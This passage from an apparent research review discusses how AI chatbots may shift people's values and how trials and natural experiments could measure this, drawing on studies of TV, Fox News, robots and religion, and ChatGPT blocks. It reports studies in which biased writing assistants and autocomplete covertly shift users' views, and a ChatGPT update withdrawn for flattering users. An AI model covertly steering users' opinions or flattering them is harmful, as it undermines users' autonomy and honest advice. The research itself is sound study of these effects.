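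Asking participants about the same acts again probably matters more for whether the change persists. Two weeks after discussing the manager and his relative, a participant may remember an argument from the conversation or the 6 they settled on. Either memory would preserve the new rating without changing what they think about favouritism in general. If their values had shifted, other judgements might have shifted too, but ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed little and inconsistently. By the definitions used for surveys, Teng and colleagues measured attitudes to particular acts rather than values.

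Changes in broad priorities may fade faster because a conversation produces them in a different way. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it temporarily makes some values more prominent in people's minds. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to directed or neutral conversations. Two weeks later, everyone would rate the acts they had discussed, rate new acts that raise the same moral issue, and complete a values questionnaire. If only the ratings of the discussed acts had changed, the conversations would have changed only specific opinions.

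A temporary effect can still have lasting consequences. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer may accept it and move to another city because personal ambition seems unusually important to them at the time. Their priorities may be back to normal by the time a survey reaches them.

### Writing tools, history summaries and the choice of comparison

AI can also influence people's opinions when they haven't asked it for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favour one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side.

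Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of it as they typed ended up closer to the AI's position than people who wrote without help, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand and used four other topics, including the death penalty. Opinions again shifted towards the suggestions, and warning people about the bias made no difference.

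Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views by almost half a point. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to cause this, but the researchers chose at random who saw suggestions, not who accepted them. People who accepted none of the pro-testing suggestions might already have had plenty of arguments for testing. The second experiment is better for checking this because it recorded people's earlier opinions. Neither experiment measured whether the shift lasted.

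These writing assistants were biased on purpose, but Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) also tested ordinary AI output in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, then asked for their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers 0.14 SD more liberal than people who read Wikipedia's. When the researchers asked the model for a liberal slant, its summaries moved opinions 0.28 SD in the liberal direction, and when they asked for a conservative slant, the summaries moved opinions 0.13 SD in the conservative direction.

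The default summaries therefore had half the effect of deliberately liberal ones, even though no one had asked for a slant. But the researchers had picked little-known events. In Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Daniel Karell says they would probably have found no effect with events as familiar as the September 11 attacks, on which people already have firm views. Firmly held values might be just as hard to change.

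Shu and colleagues compared AI with Wikipedia, but the result can depend on what AI is compared with. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Research made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, relative to topics they hadn't researched, and the shift was almost exactly the same size in both groups. If the experiment had compared chatbot users only with people who had looked nothing up, an effect of reading about politics would have looked like an effect of AI.

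Experiments should compare AI use with whatever people would have done otherwise. If chatbots mostly replace search engines, the comparison should be with search engines. The effect on values could be quite different if chatbots replace talking to a sister, or not thinking about the question at all.

### From minutes to months

Karell also says that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but that nobody yet knows whether they do. Short experiments can't rule this out. If a conversation shifts someone's priorities by 0.45 SD and 99% of the shift disappears, the remaining 0.0045 SD is far too small for any of these experiments to detect. But a hundred such conversations would add up to a lasting shift of 0.45 SD if the remainders didn't fade and all pointed the same way. It is equally possible that nothing remains, or that people become harder to influence as they get used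 to AI.

Some evidence suggests that repeated contact with AI changes how people make simpler judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people decided 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased over the experiment. Judging faces is very different from deciding what matters in life, so the result may not apply to values.

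*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that is a better model for studying longer exposure. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People assigned to personal topics received a new prompt every day, such as a request to reflect on what they were most grateful for.

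The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use, but not values. Researchers could add a values questionnaire to the same design. With about 327 people assigned to personal topics and 327 to impersonal ones, and a correlation of 0.7 between answers before and after the trial, they could detect a difference of about 0.16 SD. That would be enough to detect a lasting effect half the size of the temporary one in the neutral conversations, but not an effect of 0.05 SD.

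A trial of values would need a group without a chatbot, which Fang and colleagues didn't have. Loneliness fell a little on average over their four weeks, but they note that holidays or the season could explain it. A trial of values would also need to set how long people talk. In their trial, people chose, and those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they had been at the start. Something else in their lives could have caused both the heavier use and the loneliness. Comparing the assigned groups avoids this problem, as long as researchers don't adjust for time spent. The voices led people to talk longer, so adjusting for time removes part of the assignment's effect and can make the groups differ in other ways.

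Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers asked for. This suggests that many participants were completing a task rather than using AI as they normally would.

### Encouraging people at random

To study ordinary use over months, researchers would have to let people decide when to use AI and what for. They also can't realistically forbid a control group to use it for a year. They can instead use an encouragement design, which randomises who is encouraged to use AI. Half of the participants would get a free subscription, a short lesson and an occasional reminder, and the other half would carry on as before.

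Suppose that after six months 70% of the encouraged group use AI regularly, compared with 40% of the control group, and that the encouraged group values independence 0.03 SD more. Encouragement has changed the behaviour of only some participants:

| | Share of each group | Uses AI if encouraged | Uses AI if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use AI anyway | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Uses AI only if encouraged | 30% | Yes | No |
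| Won't use AI either way | 30% | No | No |

If encouragement affects values only by getting people to use AI, the whole difference of 0.03 SD must come from the 30% in the middle row. The effect on them is therefore

0.03 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.10 SD.

Comparing the 70% who used AI with the 30% who didn't would bring back the original problem, because people chose whether to use it. Analysts should compare everyone in the encouraged group with everyone in the control group, then divide the difference in values by the difference in the share who used AI.

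The calculation is valid only if the groups are comparable at the end as well as at the start, the encouragement does not cause anyone to use AI less, and participants do not affect each other. The first assumption may fail if the free subscription keeps people in the study who would otherwise have dropped out.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that encouragement affects values only through AI use. A reminder to "ask AI about your next big decision" might make people reflect on what they want, even if they never open the chatbot. If that alone raised scores by 0.01 SD, the groups would differ by 0.04 SD instead of 0.03, and the estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.13 SD. The analyst divides the difference between groups by 0.3, which more than triples any such error. One remedy is to send the control group the same reminders without mentioning AI, along with a gift of similar value.

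People who would have used AI anyway can cause a similar error. A free subscription might lead them to use it twice as much, or give them a better model. If this raised their scores by 0.02 SD, it would add 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 SD to the difference between the groups, and the estimate would again be about 0.13 SD. Researchers should therefore log how much people use AI, not just whether they use it.

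The result applies only to people who use AI only if encouraged. It is not direct evidence about enthusiasts, who may be the most affected, or about people who refuse to use AI. To learn about enthusiasts, researchers could pay a random half of regular users to give up AI for a few months. This would measure how far their values move back, which might be less than AI had moved them.

The trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.03 SD takes

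2 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 17,400 people per group.

Measuring everyone's values beforehand and adjusting for them would reduce the required sample to about 8,900 people per group, if answers before and after correlate at 0.7. The adjustment is safe here because researchers assign the encouragement at random. A stronger encouragement would reduce the sample further. If researchers recruited people who rarely use AI and achieved 80% use in the encouraged group against 30% in the other, the same effect of 0.10 SD would produce a difference of 0.05 SD between the groups. With the adjustment, 3,200 people per group would then be enough.

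Researchers should measure values several times during the trial and again a few months after the subscriptions end, on a schedule that doesn't depend on when participants last talked to the AI. Otherwise, in a trial of heavy users, they might detect the same brief effect that Rahman and colleagues found and mistake it for a lasting one. If the difference disappeared once people stopped using AI, the effect would depend on continued use.

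Researchers could also give everyone a subscription and decide at random which of two models each person gets. Gifts and reminders would then affect both groups equally. If the models' responses reflected different values, the two groups' priorities should move apart in the direction researchers had predicted. The trial would show whether the choice of model matters, but it would miss any effect the two models share.

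### When the control group is exposed too

Spillover, the effect that some people's AI use has on others, can bias a randomised trial in either direction. In the trial that raised the encouraged group's score by 0.03 SD, the estimated effect would be 0.10 SD without spillover. If the group's members passed on some of this change and raised the control group's score by 0.01 SD, the groups would differ by only 0.02 SD and the estimate would fall to 0.07 SD. If people in the control group instead reacted against friends who kept quoting a chatbot, their score might fall by 0.01 SD and the estimate would rise to 0.13 SD.

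Spillover that reaches both groups equally cancels out, as it does when researchers compare users with non-users, although it may be the most important part of a change in a whole population. Randomising whole towns makes it visible. Researchers could encourage a random half of the participants in some towns and nobody in others, which might give these results:

| | Rise in the value placed on independence, relative to towns without encouragement |
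|---|---|
| Encouraged people | 0.05 SD |
| Their neighbours, not encouraged | 0.02 SD |
| People in towns without encouragement | 0 |

The 0.03 SD difference between encouraged people and their neighbours again gives an effect of 0.10 SD on those who took up AI because they were encouraged. The 0.02 SD effect among the neighbours is the spillover, which a trial within a single town would have missed.

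Dividing the difference between towns by the difference in AI use would overstate the effect on new users. Participants in the encouraged towns rose by 0.035 SD on average, and 55% of them used AI, compared with 40% elsewhere. Dividing 0.035 by 0.15 gives 0.23 SD, which is more than twice the direct effect because it includes changes in people who never took up AI. It is better to report the 0.035 SD itself, as the effect of encouraging half the participants in a town.

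Randomising towns also requires more people, since neighbours resemble each other. Detecting an effect of 0.035 SD takes 12,800 independent answers per group. With 100 participants per town and a correlation of 0.02 between their answers, the sample must be larger by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3 (the design effect). Each group would then need about 38,000 people in some 380 towns. Spreading participants over more towns would reduce the total needed, but there might be too few in any one town to produce much spillover.

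Schools may be more practical. A school can give all its pupils access to AI at once, many of their friends attend the same school, and their values are probably less settled than adults'. The schools would need to be far enough apart that pupils in one group rarely mix with pupils in the other.

Neither design can shield the control group from AI-written text online or from national media that have changed because of AI. A trial conducted now can therefore measure only how additional AI use affects people who are already exposed to a good deal of AI.

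## Learning from how television, radio and the internet changed values

Earlier media reached some places years before others, so researchers could find control groups with little or no exposure. Sometimes the reason for the delay had nothing to do with local values. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an event outside their control exposes some people and not others, much as a random draw would.

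### Mountains and trust in Java

The political scientist Robert Putnam suggested that television played a major role in the decline of American civic groups. Comparing heavy viewers with light ones can't test this, because people may watch more when there is little else to do. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) gives the example of a village whose incompetent head organises few activities, so people stay at home and watch television.

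Olken therefore compared about 600 villages in East and Central Java by how many channels they could receive rather than by how much people watched. The transmitters mainly served large cities, and mountains blocked the signal to some villages while others nearby had a clear line of sight.

Distrust among villagers can't affect where mountains are, but villages behind mountains may differ from others in more than reception. Olken compared villages within the same district and adjusted for altitude and distance to towns. He then checked whether reception was related to any of 24 village characteristics, many of them measured before private television arrived. It was related to three, including whether villages had a social welfare group in 1990. After he dropped the two most extreme of the 155 subdistricts, none of the three relationships was statistically significant.

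Olken found that with each additional channel, people spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, and villages had about 7% fewer social groups. The share of people who said they generally trusted others, which averaged 25%, was 3.6 percentage points lower (about 0.08 SD). Places with good television reception usually had good radio reception too, so Olken could not separate the effects of the two.

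Olken also used national surveys from before and after 1993, when private channels began to spread beyond a few cities. Each new channel reduced the share of people who took part in any social group by 2.4 percentage points. To isolate the role of mountains, he calculated how strong each signal would be with and without them. When he used only the difference, the estimated reduction rose to 8 percentage points. He had no earlier measurements of trust, so his result on trust depends entirely on comparing villages with one another.

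The study also found that lower trust and weaker social ties did not lead to worse government, contrary to what Putnam and others had argued. All the villages were building a road with public money, and engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had really cost. Each extra channel reduced attendance at meetings about the project by about 3%, but no more money went missing. If anything, less did, although that result depended on which villages Olken included. Researchers who find a change in values should therefore measure its consequences separately.

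### Testing the assumption behind the Fox News study

Fox News, a conservative American news channel, started in October 1996. Cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and signed agreements with Fox at different times. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) studied 9,256 towns, 20% of which had the channel by November 2000.

A simple comparison suggests that Fox News cost the Republicans votes. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, their share rose by 5.9 percentage points in towns with the channel and by 7.1 points in towns without it. But the towns with Fox News were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried 45 channels on average, compared with 25 elsewhere. The estimate changed as DellaVigna and Kaplan accounted for these differences, giving more weight to towns with more voters:

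| What the comparison accounts for | Estimated effect on the Republican share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.25 points |
| Population characteristics | +0.27 points |
| Also the size of the cable system | +0.80 points |
| Also the congressional district | +0.42 points |
| The county instead of the district | +0.69 points |

An estimate that changes this much is worrying, because unmeasured differences could change it again. The estimates in the last two rows are the most credible, since they compare towns in the same area with similar populations and cable systems. DellaVigna and Kaplan tested whether more Republican towns were more likely to get Fox News. When they adjusted only for population characteristics, a town where Republicans had done 10 points better in 1996 was about 6 points more likely to have the channel. They found no such relationship among towns in the same congressional district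 with similar cable systems.

They also tested whether having Fox News in 2000 predicted earlier changes in a town's vote, which it could not have caused. It did not predict the change between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. These two checks used fewer than half the towns and had margins of error of 0.5 to 0.6 points, so they could have missed an earlier trend almost as large as the estimated effect. In a third, more precise check, towns that gained Fox News only after 2000 had not been turning Republican any faster than the others between 1996 and 2000.

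An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It gave every town equal weight, covered four fewer states and included 546 towns with doubtful data. Equal weighting alone lowers the last two estimates in the table to 0.14 and 0.40 points, of which only the second is statistically significant. Weighting by votes is a sensible way to study the average voter, but DellaVigna and Kaplan changed their method after seeing a null result.

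The estimated effect applies to everyone in a town, although few people watched. Having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents who watched it for at least one half-hour block a week by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. As in an encouragement design, dividing the change in votes by the change in viewing gives the effect on people who watched because the channel was available. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded 11% to 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The estimate fell to between 3% and 8% when they used the same votes but counted everyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer. Both estimates assume that viewers did not influence their neighbours' votes.

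The channel raised the Republican vote by about 0.7 points in Senate races too, including those it barely covered. This suggests a general political shift rather than enthusiasm for George W. Bush. But turnout also seems to have risen, especially in Democratic districts, so part of the effect may have come from conservatives who had not voted before, and who could have started voting Republican without changing their values.

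### Soap operas and cable television

Brazilian soap operas portrayed families much smaller than real ones. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) compared areas that Globo, the network that made most of the soap operas, reached at different times. In census data from 1970 to 1991, women in areas with a Globo signal had fewer children. The effect was largest among poorer women and those in the middle and later parts of their childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner.

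The date a network enters an area is weaker evidence than a mountain that blocks its signal, because the network may choose areas that are already changing. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) report that such choices do not appear to explain their result. They also use the programmes' content and the names parents gave their children to show that the soap operas mattered, not just television in general. News, advertising or a better electricity supply might also lead to smaller families, but they would not explain a link with the soap operas' content.

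In India, cable television seemed to change attitudes much faster. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used a survey of the same households in 2001, 2002 and 2003. In villages that gained cable, women became less accepting of husbands beating their wives, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and more involved in household decisions. These changes appeared the year cable arrived, and some were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

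In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reproduced most of the results using the original data and code. But they found no effect among women without any education, who made up 54% of the sample. They also found that the original paper had misdescribed one of its six questions about when a man may beat his wife. The paper described a wife whose family had not provided the expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without this question, the effect on the combined score was smaller and only marginally significant.

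A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog objects to taking the score apart in this way, because Jensen and Oster had reported a clear effect on the whole score and so didn't need to search its parts for a significant result. This is a fair defence against the charge of selective reporting, but it doesn't fix the misdescribed question. The study also had little data on change, since only 21 of its 180 villages gained cable during the survey. Its results make a rapid change in attitudes plausible, but the size of that change is uncertain.

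The replication also found that cable increased women's autonomy specifically in households that did not own a television, according to 3ie, which supported the replication and also published Jensen and Oster's reply. These women may have watched at a neighbour's house or been influenced by people who did. If so, comparing television owners with non-owners would have missed this effect, just as comparing AI users with non-users misses the effect of indirect exposure to AI.

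Mobile internet is more like AI than television is, because its users choose much of what they see. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) followed the spread of mobile broadband through regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell as coverage grew, but only where the internet was uncensored, so the effect depended on what people could read online.

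### What these studies suggest about AI

These studies measured attitudes and behaviour, often after years of exposure, rather than priorities among broad values, so they are only a rough guide to the size of an AI effect on values. On a vote split almost evenly between two parties, one standard deviation (SD) is about 50 percentage points, so the Fox News effect of 0.42 to 0.69 points is only about 0.01 SD across a whole town. In Java, trust fell by about 0.08 SD per channel. An average AI effect of a few hundredths of an SD would be in line with these results, while one of half an SD would be far larger.

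Detecting a shift as small as the Fox News effect would take roughly 80,000 to 220,000 independent answers per survey wave, by the formula used earlier for two waves. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect it because election results record the choices of everyone who votes. Researchers studying AI could use records of births, marriages, divorces, donations and votes in the same way. Using these records also avoids the problem of people having a chatbot fill in a questionnaire for them.

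But the job applications in Riyadh showed that behaviour can change while values stay the same. In Java, television may have left people less time for meetings, although the fall in trust suggests this was not the whole explanation. A change in behaviour is better evidence of a change in values if survey answers move in the same direction.

The studies measured effects after very different periods:

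| Medium | Outcome | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Cable television in India | Attitudes to women | In the year cable arrived |
| Fox News | Voting | After four years, and again after eight |
| Private television in Indonesia | Social groups and trust | About ten years after private channels began to spread |
| Globo in Brazil | Number of children | In censuses spanning two decades |

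These times reflect when researchers had data, and the effects may have begun earlier. The Fox News effect had not faded by 2004, and it was larger by 2008, when the channel had more viewers and had become more conservative. ChatGPT is now four years old, about the age Fox News was at the 2000 election. If AI had an effect of the same size, the current values surveys would almost certainly miss it.

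### Why AI is harder to study

Television needed transmitters or cables, which took years to build and left some places without coverage. ChatGPT reached people through phones, computers and internet connections they already had. Terrain therefore doesn't create neighbouring villages that both have the internet but differ in whether they have chatbots. Places without any connection lack chatbots, but they also lack social media, online news and search engines. Comparing them with connected places would not separate the effect of chatbots from the effects of the others, much as Olken could not separate the effect of television from that of radio.

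Few places with internet access are free of AI, so researchers usually have to compare places with more exposure to places with less. If AI shifts its users' values by 0.05 SD, a region where 60% of people use it will differ from one where 50% do by only 0.005 SD. Even the Fox News study, which had results from thousands of towns, could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.008 SD. Its control group was also partly exposed, because about 2.6% of residents in towns where cable did not carry Fox News still watched it, perhaps by satellite. Indirect exposure to AI is probably much more common.

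Everyone who watched a Globo soap opera saw the same small families, so researchers could predict the direction of any effect on viewers. A chatbot may encourage one user to have children and help another decide against it. These effects could cancel out in the birth rate, so researchers would also need to check how much family sizes vary or study a group that mostly gets similar advice.

Fox News changed over the years, as AI models do, but researchers can watch recordings of its old broadcasts. They can't recover most of what a chatbot told its users in 2023 unless the users or the company share their records. Companies sometimes delay or block access to AI in particular countries, which creates gaps more like those in television coverage.

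## Comparing places where AI arrived at different times

The most developed attempt to link AI to changing values across places predates the spread of chatbots. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, tested whether religion lost ground faster where people had more contact with robots and AI. They reasoned that people turn to religion partly for practical help, for instance when they fall ill or run short of money, and may need it less if machines seem able to solve such problems. Their paper combines five studies:

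| Where and when | Measure of exposure | Measure of religion |
|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Number of industrial robots | Share who call religion important in their daily life |
| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots, 2010–2015 | Share who call religion important in their life |
| New Zealand, 69,021 people, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in a person's occupation | Belief in God |
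| A food manufacturer in Indonesia, 238 employees, three weeks | How often a person dealt with AI at work | Importance of religion and religious practice in the past week |
| Experiment with 1,371 people | Reading about AI or about other science | Whether the reading strengthened their faith |

### Robots and religion

In countries with many robots (one SD above the average), religiosity fell by about 3% per decade. In countries with few (one SD below), it rose by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Jackson and colleagues adjusted for population, GDP per person, mobile phones, access to electricity, and views on issues such as divorce, abortion and women's right to a job. Data on those views existed for only 49 of the 68 countries, so the 3% figure comes from those 49. If the figure means percentage points, the fall is about 0.06 SD per decade on a question that divides people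 fairly evenly. That is about half the minimum speed that counted as movement on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

Robots may not have caused the decline in religion. Countries that install many robots tend to have older and better-educated populations, and the analysis doesn't adjust for age or education. The data also start in 2006, when car makers had been using robots for decades, so they can't show whether these countries were already becoming less religious at a different rate before robots arrived.

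Later research by Jörg Stolz and colleagues offers a rival explanation. *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline*, from Oxford's Department of Sociology, reports their finding that religion tends to decline across generations in the same order. People first attend worship less, then consider religion less important, and finally stop identifying with it. The study used surveys from more than 100 countries, according to Religion News Service's *Religion is declining worldwide in a predictable sequence, study argues* (2025). If the finding is right, the importance of religion should fall fastest in countries partway through the sequence. Many industrial countries could be at that stage, whether or not they adopted robots. Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the robot data that tests this.

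Comparing areas within the United States removes differences in national history and law. Religiosity again fell by about 3% per decade in areas where the number of robots grew quickly, and showed no clear change in areas where the number grew slowly. Jackson and colleagues adjusted for income, unemployment, population and how many residents had not moved. But they had only one growth figure for each area, so they couldn't tell whether the growth in robots or the decline in religiosity came first.

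The New Zealand panel can show whether the same person loses faith after moving into a more exposed job. People whose occupations scored one standard deviation above the average for programming had 45% lower odds of believing in God than people at the average, but that mostly compares different people. When Jackson and colleagues looked at changes within individuals, using 5,542 people who took part at least six times, a rise in exposure was associated with only 2% lower odds of believing. If half of a group believed in God, a 2% fall in the odds would reduce the share to 49.5%. Exposure was scored by occupation, so a person's score changed only if they changed occupation. A teacher who began using AI every day would have kept the same score. Someone who left a farm for a software company probably changed friends and city too, which could also have affected their belief.

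In Indonesia, the researchers asked employees directly how much contact they had with AI. Those who reported more contact were less religious a week later, even after adjustment for how religious they had been at the start. But the first questionnaire measured general religious commitment and fundamentalism, while the second measured religious thoughts and practice over the past week, so the study did not observe anyone becoming less religious. Less religious employees may also have adopted AI sooner. In other research, Jackson and colleagues found that religious people view automation less favourably, even after accounting for their views on science.

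Only the experiment assigned exposure at random. Participants read three short texts, either about advances in AI, including ChatGPT, or about science, including photosynthesis. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each text strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. Ratings were 0.71 points lower in the AI group than in the science group, and among religious participants the gap was 1.05 points. However, a low rating doesn't show that a text weakened anyone's faith. The science texts may have inspired more religious feeling than the AI texts did. Measuring faith before and after, and adding a third group that read about neither topic, would have distinguished this from a loss of faith in the AI group.

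The studies are consistent enough to make an effect of automation on religion plausible, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. They are even weaker evidence about chatbots, because industrial robots don't talk with people about subjects like divorce, and almost all the data on people's lives predate ChatGPT. Repeating the comparison with chatbot use in place of robots would fix the measure of exposure but not the main problem, which is that countries and people adopt technology for reasons connected with their values.

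### Events that changed access to generative AI

A natural experiment would make a better comparison. Several events have suddenly changed people's access to AI, but no published study seems to have used any of them to estimate AI's effect on values.

| Event | Whose access changed | For how long | How people get round it | Could values move in that time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Everyone in Italy | About four weeks in 2023 | VPNs, other chatbots | Hardly |
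| No official ChatGPT service, as in China and Russia | Whole populations | Years | VPNs, local chatbots | Yes |
| Estonia's school programme | About 20,000 pupils at first | Since January 2026 | Pupils outside it use ordinary chatbots | Possibly, over several years |
| Malta's free subscriptions | Residents aged 14 and over who take a course | One year each | Others use free versions or pay | Possibly |
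| School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles | Pupils, at school | The 2026–27 school year | Phones and computers at home | Possibly, but exposure may barely change |
| Outages | One company's users everywhere | Usually hours | Another chatbot | No |
| Abrupt model changes | One company's users everywhere | Days to months | Another chatbot | Possibly, if the change lasts |

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns. It gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)), and DW reported that the service returned around then. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new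 version of their software on a given day fell by about half on the first two working days of the block. Over the next three working days there was no detectable difference. The initial drop was the only significant result among eight in the main comparison, so it is rather fragile.

Many Italians probably got around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the study, found that Google searches about VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three. We would expect this pattern if people soon regained access. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Italian programmers' productivity fell 8.7%. This estimate uses only the first week of the block because workarounds would weaken the effect later.

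The same problem would make an effect on values almost impossible to find. Suppose a fifth of Italians used ChatGPT, half of them got round the block, and losing access shifted a person's values by 0.05 SD. The national average would then move by

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 SD.

Researchers would need about 1.25 million independent answers from each country in each period to detect this by comparing Italy with another country before and during the block. A shift of 0.05 SD within four weeks is already a generous assumption.

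**Countries without official access.** OpenAI's restrictions on some countries have lasted long enough for values to change, but people evade them too. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) searched scientific preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". It estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was higher in countries where OpenAI restricts access than elsewhere. The public may have used it less, because scientists have unusual reasons to want help with English. But China, one of the restricted countries, also has many chatbots of its own, so comparing it with Japan would mostly compare people who use different models, in countries that differ in many other ways. The comparison might reveal an effect of the models' different values, but not the effect of having AI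 at all.

Estonia's AI Leap programme covers whole schools, so pupils don't choose whether to take part. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, all 154 upper secondary schools joined in the pilot year, and about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 gained access to a learning app in late January 2026. The app uses ChatGPT's technology, but it asks pupils questions rather than writing their essays. By March, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of those, or less than a fifth of all pupils with access, used the app each week. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students had already been using ordinary AI tools for schoolwork, so the programme mainly adds a different kind of AI.

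The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app. Its listed outcomes include learning, motivation and persistence, but not values. The researchers have access to pupils' chat logs, and OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes measurement tools designed to follow pupils over time. Adding a short values questionnaire would take little extra work. There is also local interest in the question. The programme's foundation commissioned an independent risk analysis that lists the survival of the Estonian language and culture among 12 areas of risk, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

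In May 2026 Malta's government began offering residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus once they complete a course on AI (The Next Web, *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT*, 2026). They can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead (Thian, *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*). People who finish a course to get a chatbot are likely to differ from those who don't, so a difference in values between the two groups may not be due to the chatbot. Comparing all of Malta with another country avoids this problem, but if national averages swing by 0.05 SD from year to year, as in the earlier example, two surveys in each country could detect only a difference of 0.28 SD or more, however many people they included. The government could have learned far more by admitting people to the course in a random order.

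**New York and Los Angeles.** In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children up to eighth grade, according to the Mayor's Office (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It makes exceptions for pupils who have disabilities, are learning English or are in career programmes. K-12 Dive reports that Los Angeles restricted access for all pupils, but that previously only those aged 13 or over could use approved tools, and only after some instruction. The official rules for younger children there may therefore hardly have changed.

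Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that schools will struggle to enforce the restrictions because generative AI is now part of Google Search, Canva, PowerPoint and translation tools. Los Angeles has told pupils not to interact with AI search summaries, but pupils will still see them. They can also use a chatbot at home, where they are more likely to ask about a quarrel with a friend.

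Screen time is a confounder in both cities. New York introduced screen limits along with its moratorium, and Los Angeles had already restricted screens, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes. If pupils' values changed relative to those in other districts, less time on laptops could be the reason. Comparing eighth-graders with ninth-graders in New York would not help much, because high schools may offer AI only in small pilots, mostly for a few minutes a week, and pupils change schools at that age. Researchers would also have to run their own survey, since the major values surveys leave out children this young. They should start soon, because the moratoriums may be short-lived. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but those bans did not last, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's two largest school districts impose AI moratoriums*.

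Chatbot outages happen for reasons unrelated to users' values, but they end too soon to change those values. Researchers could use an outage to find out what people do without a chatbot, such as asking a friend, searching the web or waiting. That would help them decide what to compare chatbot use with in an experiment.

A lasting change to a model is more promising. If a company made its chatbot more deferential overnight, researchers could compare its users with those of a rival before and after. But they would need to have measured values shortly before the change, which is hard because companies rarely announce such changes early. Companies also sometimes reverse them, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much. Software companies often test two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, and a company that did this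 with its chatbot could run a much better study by surveying both groups.

### When places gain access one after another

Access to AI often spreads in stages, which researchers call staggered adoption. Places still waiting for it can be compared with places that already have it. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) estimates that AI wrote more than half of the petitions from people with access during those weeks. It compares everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the tool, and finds that the tool changed the petitions but not how they fared. Once Australia had the tool too, petitions in all the countries again followed parallel trends.

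Results can mislead when there are several start dates and the effect grows over time. Suppose one region gets AI just after the first of three surveys and another just after the second. In both, AI raises the importance of independence by 0.02 SD by the next survey and by 0.06 SD by the one after that. Nothing else changes:

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
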